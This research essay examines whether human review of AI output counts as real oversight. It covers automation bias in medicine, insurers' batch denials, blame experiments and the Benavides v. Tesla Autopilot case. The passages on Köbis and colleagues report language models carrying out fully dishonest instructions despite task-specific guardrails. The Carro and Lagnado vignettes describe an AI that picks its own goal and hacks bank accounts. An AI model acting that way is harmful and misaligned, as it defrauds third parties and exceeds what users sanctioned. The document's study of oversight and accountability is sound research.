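Chanda and colleagues' result fits a larger pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the doctor does. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by roughly 0.23.

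When people were better at the task than the AI, people and AI together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same interface and the same AI accuracy of 73%, people identified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with help, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, which supports making competence a condition of real review.

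Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

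Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, and results varied greatly between experiments. The findings about division of labor and explanations are correlational. The team's checks of the agents' work were also small. But the main finding has now held for two generations of AI.

This evidence counts against the simplest version of the delegation claim. If people accepted every output, the combination would score the same as the AI alone, so when the AI is the better performer and the combination scores lower, people must be rejecting some of its good outputs. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial in which GPT-4 alone scored far above the doctors using it. The 50 physicians worked on up to six written cases in an hour. They spent about nine minutes on each case with or without the model, so they had time to think,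 but most of the model's advantage did not reach their answers.

Two later trials, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), had similar results. In the first, from 2025, physicians with GPT-4 made better patient-care decisions than those without it and took longer, but did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the second, from 2026, physicians improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

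Volunteers in an experiment know that someone is scoring their judgment, and they see few cases, so a doctor on a night shift may defer to AI more than they do. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also criticizes studies that only compare performance with and without AI, because averages don't show how people and AI worked together. The same average can come from people who weigh every output and from people who accept most outputs unread and reject a few at random.

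### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. Green distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the doctor prescribes the proposed drug although the letter in her hand mentions the patient's allergy. In an error of omission, she does not check for a dangerous interaction with another drug because the program showed no warning.

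Recent experiments have found the bias at very different rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. The AI was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. There were too few cases for the planned statistical tests, so these results are only descriptive.

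The 7% rate is low partly because most assessments gave the experts no wrong advice to resist. In cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found that physicians kept their correct answer 65% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a citation seemed to support it.

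The groups are small, but their results complicate the condition about information. Designers add citations so that doctors can check the machine's output. These physicians did check, and what they read often persuaded them to drop a correct answer. Although the patient gets the wrong drug in both cases, a doctor who is misled by the sources has made a decision in a sense that a doctor who never reads them has not.

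Training seems to help, within limits. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which those with more training had much lower odds of automation bias, though they judged written cases rather than images. Sánchez reviews a trial in which incorrect advice misled even physicians who had taken an AI literacy course, and a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

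Evidence from practice is older and less controlled. In one study cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease consultation, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Outside medicine, Green reports that London police judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. He also cites a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

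### Does relying on AI erode skill?

Doctors can be competent when a hospital installs a program and no longer be competent three years later. The best-known figures on this come from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. After doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths, they found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Sánchez classes this as a signal and not a demonstrated effect, because it is a single before-and-after comparison, and the patients or the workload could also have changed.

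In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
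| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found neither a lasting gain nor a loss of skill in either group. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but made no significant difference to the experienced ones.

The Norwegian design is stronger in one respect, since it followed the same doctors through all three phases. But three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the margin of error for that group allows for a moderate loss or a moderate gain. The two studies also measured different things. Together they leave open whether a few months of AI use weakens doctors' own skills, and neither covers the longer period that Bainbridge's argument is about. Some of Anthropic's engineers similarly worry that they will lose the skills they need to criticize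 the code AI writes.

The hospital could test this for the antibiotic program with little effort. For one week each quarter, doctors could record their own choice before seeing the program's. The hospital could then see whether they can still choose well, and how often they give up their choice when the program disagrees.

### What usage logs can and cannot show

Company logs cover far more people than any experiment. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no input. The two automated patterns are plain directives, such as a request to translate a document, and "feedback loops", such as a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) lists the other three patterns, which count as augmentation: task iteration,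 validation and learning. Augmentation made up 52% of conversations on the Claude.ai website in November 2025, according to Anthropic, and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

On its public dashboard, Anthropic describes people who augment their work as collaborating with Claude and people who automate it as delegating to Claude. This sense of delegation is looser than the one based on what someone would do with a bad output. The person who asked for a more casual email had reviewed the draft and found fault with it, but her conversation counts as automated. If a doctor asks Claude to explain three antibiotics and prescribes the first one on the list, the conversation would probably count as learning, which is a form of augmentation.

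The June report also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translation scores low because the text largely determines the answer, and building a website scores high because it involves many choices. This rating is closer to Ashby's idea of measuring selection, and it can differ from the classification of a task as augmentation or automation. Someone who hands over a translation has automated the task but delegated few choices, while someone who works through ten rounds on a website may have left most of the choices to Claude.

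Users gave Claude an average of 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, its tool for programming and other long tasks, than in chat or in Cowork, its tool for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 exchanges between the user and Claude, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

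People who delegated more to AI did not report learning less. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their usage, and 68% said they learned more with AI, with roughly the same share among light and heavy delegators. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode while people feel they are learning. The March report found that people who had used Claude for six months or more were less likely to give plain directives and more likely to iterate, though people who disliked Claude may have stopped using it before then.

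Anthropic also uses the classification to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, giving automated uses full weight and augmentative uses half. However, the transcripts don't show what people do with the output afterwards.

Inside Anthropic, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees by August 2026. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees built tools to monitor the agents in response. Bainbridge similarly expected that operators could judge whether a result was acceptable but couldn't follow every step. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human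 input. A company under pressure to remove those delays has a reason to ask for fewer approvals or make each one quicker.

### Insurance denials and military targets

Outside the laboratory, the insurer Cigna is the clearest case of approval as delegation. The average review time of 1.2 seconds per claim that the AMA cited came from a 2023 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. ProPublica reported that a Cigna system flagged claims for tests the company did not cover for the patient's diagnosis, and that company doctors then signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine services, and that the patients had already received their care.

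The doctors had the competence to judge the claims and, at least formally, the authority to refuse, but they lacked the time and did not use the information. Some claims may have received real attention, since an average can hide variation, but if 1% of them got two minutes each, no recorded time would be left for the other 99%. The system therefore determined nearly all of these denials.

Cigna might answer that matching a diagnosis to a list needs no medical judgment. That would be a reason to automate the task openly, but it wouldn't explain why the company had a doctor sign. The case is also the best support for the premise that outsiders don't check, since the public learned how the reviews worked from journalists.

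Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023, and in 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. In a separate suit, families allege that UnitedHealth let an algorithm's estimates of how long patients would need care after a hospital stay override doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff. In 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the families' claim for breach of contract to go ahead, because the policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The families argue that this was a promise and that UnitedHealth broke it. Neither ruling establishes that the allegations are true.

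The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, wants insurers to disclose "whether a qualified physician reviewed the decision", according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. Cigna could have truthfully answered yes. A requirement to report how many minutes doctors spent on each review, and what share of proposed denials they rejected, would have been harder to meet just by having doctors sign off.

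Military targeting is harder to judge because the facts are in dispute. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start of the war on Iran that year. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

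A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the comparison with Cigna is weak because many officers can work at once and planners may have prepared targets weeks earlier. Of the reported causes, only over-reliance on the software would make this a case of delegation through approval. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer with an hour to review the target might still have approved the strike in good faith. If commanders ignored warnings, someone noticed the problem but lacked the authority to stop the strike. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need to know how long each reviewer spent on the target, what the reviewer saw, and how often reviewers rejected proposed targets. Amodei's assurance that a human makes the final decision doesn't provide any of this information.

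### Fewer cases and more time

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures come from asking people to approve too much, too quickly, and that reviewers with fewer cases and enough time for each would be less prone to them.

Suppose the hospital writes 200 antibiotic prescriptions a day and the program gets 10 of them wrong. If doctors review all 200 at the rates in the first example, 9.9 errors remain. The hospital could instead use simple rules to pick out the 10 riskiest cases, such as patients with unread referral letters or unusual infections. Suppose half of these are wrong. A pharmacist who specializes in antibiotics spends 15 minutes on each, or two and a half hours in total. She catches four of the five errors and wrongly changes one in 20 of the correct proposals. About 6.25 errors remain, or 3.1% of prescriptions.

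Most of the improvement comes from how the 10 cases are selected. If the hospital picked them at random, only one in 20 would be wrong, and the same pharmacist would do slightly more harm than good.

The Swedish breast-screening trial worked on a similar principle. The program scored each mammogram for risk. A radiologist still read every image, and a second radiologist read those with the highest scores, where another reading was most likely to matter. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. The result fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI do better with different parts of a task.

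With selective review, the hospital can fairly say that AI augments the pharmacist's judgment only in the 10 cases she studies. The program chooses the drug in the other 190, and about five of those choices are wrong. A doctor's click on "accept" would not make the program's choices the doctor's own.

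## Who gets blamed when a person works with a machine

Critics of the augmentation framing expect colleagues, managers and the patient's family to blame the doctor who clicked "accept" if one of the program's five wrong choices in a day harms the patient. Courts may judge the case differently.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation for being faultless.

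One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so the Airbus switched to a mode in which the computer no longer stopped the pilots from stalling it. One junior pilot pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to push it down. The other pushed down, but the controls gave neither man any feel for what his colleague was doing. The wings then met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning went silent. It started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

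French investigators listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish argues that American regulations also favored blaming the pilots. They make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, when the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

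Elish connects the blaming of users who had little control over an outcome to the promise that computers will help workers, not replace them. An earlier abstract, in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, opens with that promise and the assurance that a human in the loop can always overrule the machine. Her argument supports the claim that the augmentation framing shifts blame to these users.

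The pilots of Flight 447 had some control, with enough altitude and information to recover, and Elish grants that their actions mattered. In another of her cases, the operators had less control, and the press blamed the computer instead. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, when technicians typed commands quickly and the screen wrongly indicated that no dose had been given. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had worked on it for months before the public heard of it. People may therefore blame operators most when the operators could have done something and the accident is recent.

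Elish studied what journalists and investigators wrote after accidents. Her cases cannot show how much of the blame came from the way the machine was described, because no one can rerun an accident like Flight 447 with a different description of the autopilot. Experiments can test that. Engineers have also tried to measure how much of an outcome a user determines.

### Measuring a person's share

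Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the outcome that the machine's behavior leaves undetermined. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, the unit Ashby used for selection. If the values of X occur with probabilities p, then

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

When a machine recommends Y and a person then chooses X, the formula is

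responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once we know the recommendation, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if the recommendation determines the choice and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose that two drugs cover the infections on a ward. The program proposes each of them half the time, and the doctor follows it in 90% of cases, whichever drug it proposes. Program and doctor then agree on the first drug in 45% of cases, agree on the second in 45%, and disagree in each of the two possible ways in 5%. These four probabilities give H(X,Y) = 1.469 bits, while H(Y) and H(X) are 1 bit each. Her responsibility is (1.469 − 1)/1, or 47%. Other rates of agreement give these results:

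| Proposals she follows | Her causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 98% | 14% |
| 100% | 0% |

At 50% her choices have nothing to do with the program's, since she would match it half the time by tossing a coin.

The coin also shows a weakness in the formula, which measures whether the doctor's choices vary independently of the program's but not whether they are any good. A doctor who overrides one proposal in ten at random scores 47%. A doctor who reads every file and finds the program right each time scores zero, the same as one who never looks. Like Ashby's bits, the measure also leaves out how much harm a choice does. And because it averages over many cases, it can't show whether the doctor had the referral letter in the case where it mattered.

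Measuring an operator's share of responsibility is useful for comparing designs. Douer and Meyer modeled a weapon system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets while a human operator makes the final decision on every shot. They assumed that the operator used all the available information rationally. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share of responsibility fell below 20%. It made no difference in the model whether the operator had to approve an attack or step in to stop one, because the operator received the same information either way. The model leaves out time, so this result might not hold for a real operator who has only seconds to object.

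If the operator and designers weighed the possible mistakes very differently, the operator's share of responsibility rose to 40–50%, even with a machine three times as sensitive, because a rational operator relies less on advice that serves other people's priorities. For example, a doctor who knows that the vendor tuned a program to save money on drugs would have a reason to override it more often, which would make her more responsible by this measure.

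### Zero responsibility in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the formula to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor on each of the factory's 30 milk containers signals to the control room when the container is empty, and the operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk.

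The researchers calculated that an ideal operator would always press the button. About 99.975% of alerts are correct, and operators thought they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about nine times in ten. So even when an operator believes a container still holds milk, the alert is right in about 99.78% of cases. Pressing the button then carries a 0.22% chance of losing 5,040 shekels, an average loss of about 11 shekels. Climbing a ladder to look delays production, which costs 750 shekels whenever the alert was right, or about 748 on average. Because the alert determines the action, H(X|Y) is zero, and so is the operator's responsibility.

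Five people at the factory, each with a different job, then judged three imagined incidents. In the first, an operator flushed a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, and the factory lost 2,000 liters of milk. The real control-room operator assigned the imagined one little responsibility. The real shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar scores, several of them because the operator had not consulted the supervisor. In the third incident, the operator doubted an alert, climbed up to look, and found the container empty. Most of the five thought the check was sensible, but three of them held the operator responsible for the delay, so operators could be blamed whether or not they checked first.

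Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal, and the zero describes an ideal operator rather than the logged behavior of a real one. The managers can also reasonably reply that somebody knew the container was full that morning, and that a phone call would have saved the milk. An average over thousands of alerts does not capture this. But the same reasoning applies to the factory, which knew how often the sensors failed and could have had the system compare each alert with the time of the last refill.

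### Who people blame when both make a mistake

Five answers from one dairy are too few to establish a general habit. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports five experiments with larger groups. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, was in charge, and in most versions a second was supposed to step in if needed. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. When only one driver had erred, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was the human or the machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less than the human.

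The average ratings for each version appear in the preprint, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. In the second experiment, with 779 American participants, the ratings for a car that failed to swerve were as follows:

| Who controls the car | Rating of the person in the car | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
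| Person drives, machine can step in | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine drives, person can step in | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Whether a machine shifts blame to its user depends on the baseline. A person who supervises a car's automated driving gets more than twice as much blame as a person in a car that drives itself, and the maker gets 16 points less. But the supervisor gets about as much blame as the driver of an ordinary car. A doctor who used to prescribe alone is like the ordinary driver, so if the pattern carries over, working with the program would leave her blame about the same. The vendor would get less blame than it would for a program that prescribed by itself.

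The size of the effect is also uncertain. When both erred, the human's rating exceeded the machine's by about 17 points in the first two experiments. The gap was 11 points when 375 people read imitation newspaper articles, and only 2.6 when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same kind of article. The last figure is the best guide to public opinion. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) cites two studies with the opposite result, in which people blamed drivers less than automated cars, and one in health care in which people and AI received similar blame.

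Their own experiments suggest what the ratings depend on. British and American participants read that an AI system had hacked bank accounts after an exchange with a user. In one version, the user told it to break into the accounts. In another, he only asked it to "generate money quickly", and it chose the method. In a third, he just mentioned that he needed funds for a political campaign, and the AI system set itself the goal. Between 52 and 56 people rated each version.

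| Who chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 87 | 47 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

People blamed whoever had chosen the harmful method, which supports the critics' assumption that blame follows the decision. But they blamed humans more than AI for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked for money and a human decided to hack the bank, participants rated the human's blame at 94 and the AI's at 25. The human's rating was 20 points higher than the AI's had been when it chose to hack the bank. When another version added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated the developer as a major cause of the harm. The user's ratings fell, while the AI's hardly changed.

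The prescription program is hard to fit into this pattern because the program picks the drug and the doctor approves it. If participants learned that the doctor approves 200 proposals a shift, they might judge her like the user who asked for money and left the method open. If they learned only that the program "supports her decision," they might judge her like the user who ordered the break-in. The experiments make it plausible that the label affects blame in this way, but they do not test it, because each version changed the facts of the story along with the words.

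### Radiologists before mock jurors

Experiments with imagined malpractice cases are closer to the doctor's situation. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, in one case a brain bleed. They judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI system had found the abnormality than if no AI was involved. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that they were more lenient if the AI had missed it too.

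AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants also judged a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI less harshly when they were told how often it made mistakes. An invented example shows why error rates should matter. Suppose that 10 scans in 1,000 contain a bleed, and that the AI flags nine of them along with 5% of the healthy scans. About 50 of its 59 or so flags are then false, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right. Someone told only that "the AI caught it" would not know this.

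A follow-up study used the same brain bleed but varied how the radiologist worked with the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants each read one of two versions. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the radiologist in one version looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and called it normal. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The radiologist made the same error in both versions, but nearly 75% of participants found a failure in the duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53% after two.

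The same asymmetry appears in decisions about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice got no similar benefit. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, similarly report that American lay jurors more often hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations than for accepting them, but note that in some countries court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, shape that judgment.

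In these results, people blame the doctor more when she overrules the program and turns out to be wrong than when she follows it. This conflicts with the simplest version of the blame claim, in which accepting the program's proposal is what makes her a crumple zone. Without the power to refuse, she would be augmented in name only, but using that power exposes her to the most blame. A doctor who knows this has a reason to click "accept" even when she has doubts, which would leave more of her decisions to the program. The hospital could weaken that incentive by recording her own choice before she sees the proposal, much as in the second version of the radiologist's case, and by publishing the program's error rate.

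### Do the words themselves matter?

The best evidence that labels matter comes from cars. In a survey published in 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about driver-assistance systems identified only by name. Almost half, 48%, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot". For each of the four other names, such as "Traffic Jam Assist", a third or fewer thought so. All five systems needed an attentive driver. Some of the difference may reflect what people had already heard about Tesla, which sells Autopilot, rather than the name itself.

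The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety came closer to a controlled test in 2020. Its researchers introduced the same system to one group as "AutonoDrive", with a briefing that stressed what it could do, and to another as "DriveAssist", with a briefing that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group more often overestimated what the system could do. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It measured drivers' beliefs before any accident and didn't examine whom people blamed afterwards. Still, it suggests a trade-off for critics of the augmentation label. A name that promises assistance may lead people to blame the user when something goes wrong, but it may also lead her to watch the machine more closely.

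Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, varied how a story described an AI system that had helped to make a painting. When the story described the system as a tool, participants gave more responsibility to the artist who used it. When it described the system as an agent, they shifted responsibility from the artist toward the technologist who had built it. This is the most direct evidence that a label can move responsibility to or from a user, since the story's characters stayed the same. It is unclear whether the effect holds when a patient is harmed, because people have stronger feelings about patients and clearer expectations of professional duty toward them.

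Carro and Lagnado retold the story of Henry Brown's vague request for money and changed little except the description of the AI system. They now described it as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Brown's request was the same, but his blame fell from 50 to 28. When he had ordered the break-in himself, the new description made no significant difference. The added detail might have drawn attention away from him or made the theft seem more deliberate on the machine's part. The comparison is weaker than a single randomized test because the two descriptions went to groups recruited for different experiments.

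No study seems to have directly tested "augments" against "automates", though one would be cheap to run. Participants could all read the same story, in which a program proposes a drug, a doctor clicks "accept" and the patient has an allergic reaction. One group would read that the program augments the doctor's judgment, another that it automates the choice of drug, and a third would read neither phrase. All three groups would then rate how much they blame the doctor, the hospital and the vendor. The third group matters most because it would show how much blame the doctor gets just for accepting the proposal. If ratings varied by about 30 points between people, as they roughly did in Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 560 people per group. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that the label adds to the doctor's blame rests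 on analogy with cars and paintings.

### Delegating as a way to escape blame

Blame can also move in the other direction, because a person may hand a task to a machine to feel less responsible for it. Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature, which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves, and about 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only set a goal, by turning a dial between accuracy and profit, more than four in five cheated.

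The result held whether people chose to delegate or had to, but it depended on how exactly they had to spell out the lie. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can avoid facing what she is doing, which she could not do if she had to write the rule "if the die shows a one, report a six." In further studies, people gave written instructions to language models and to other humans. They did not always ask the machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Guardrails written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually did not end it.

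Carro and Lagnado's ratings suggest that observers also blame delegators less when their instructions are vague. Henry Brown received a blame rating of 87 when he ordered the break-in and 50 when he only asked for money. Someone who wants a forbidden result therefore has two reasons to be vague, to ease her conscience and to protect her reputation. Awad and Levine similarly worry that judges may rely on a risk score partly so that others will blame the algorithm if a defendant they release commits a crime.

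The augmentation framing is useful here because telling a user that the machine only assists her, and that the decision is hers, makes it harder for her to treat its output as somebody else's doing. Shneiderman objected to talk of autonomous agents in 1997 for much the same reason. But Köbis and colleagues did not vary the label, and their participants gained from lying, so the study can't show that calling a program a tool would have kept them honest.

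It also matters who is delegating. The doctor who clicks "accept" gives the program no goal, and she earns nothing from a worse drug. A hospital manager who sets the same program to favor cheaper antibiotics is much more like the person at the dial. The manager never has to write a rule giving some patients a weaker drug. If the patient's family reads that the program augments the doctor's judgment, they may never think to ask who set it.

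## Legal liability for assistive and autonomous systems

A lawyer for the patient's family has reason to ask who set the program to favor cheaper drugs, because each additional defendant is another possible source of compensation. The lawyer's chance of success depends partly on whether the law treats the system as helping its user or replacing her. Engineers and lawmakers have made that distinction most clearly for cars.

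### When a driver must supervise

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, which regulators and courts use widely.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly |
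| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and can reach a safe stop by itself | Nothing while it is driving |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

At Level 2 of driving automation, the person in the driver's seat is still the driver, even if she has not touched the pedals for an hour. From Level 3 upward, she may stop watching the road while the system drives, so it is much harder to blame her for a crash she did not see coming.

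A driving feature's automation level depends on what the maker designed it to do, not on how well it drives. A company can therefore sell a very capable system at Level 2 and leave the responsibility with its customers. As the system improves, those customers have less reason to watch it, which Bainbridge predicted of operators in general.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S toward a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of Level 2 features, and was pressing the accelerator to exceed the system's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

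The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away, and displayed a visual alert while the driver was looking at the floor.

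Tesla lost the case, although it would have won if the SAE level alone determined liability. McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed, and he agreed that stopping for signs was his responsibility. An expert for the plaintiffs conceded that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

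The plaintiffs' case was about the three months before those five seconds, during which McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and carrying on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. Its manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane country road. The car checked his attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, and according to Tesla it detected his hands there during the 20 seconds before the crash. But a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is paying attention, as is a click on "accept" for a doctor.

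In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed some claims but sent those of defective design and failure to warn to a jury. She reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. CBT News reports that Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total compensatory damages of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

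It is uncertain whether the name "Autopilot" contributed to this crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator, had called the name misleading because it suggests that drivers are not in control. But the plaintiffs' expert on automation had no study showing that the name confused users, and only 47 of 675 drivers in a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany thought the car could drive itself. McGee said that statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had not affected his decision to buy. The jury could find the design defective on the evidence about strikeouts and roads without blaming the name.

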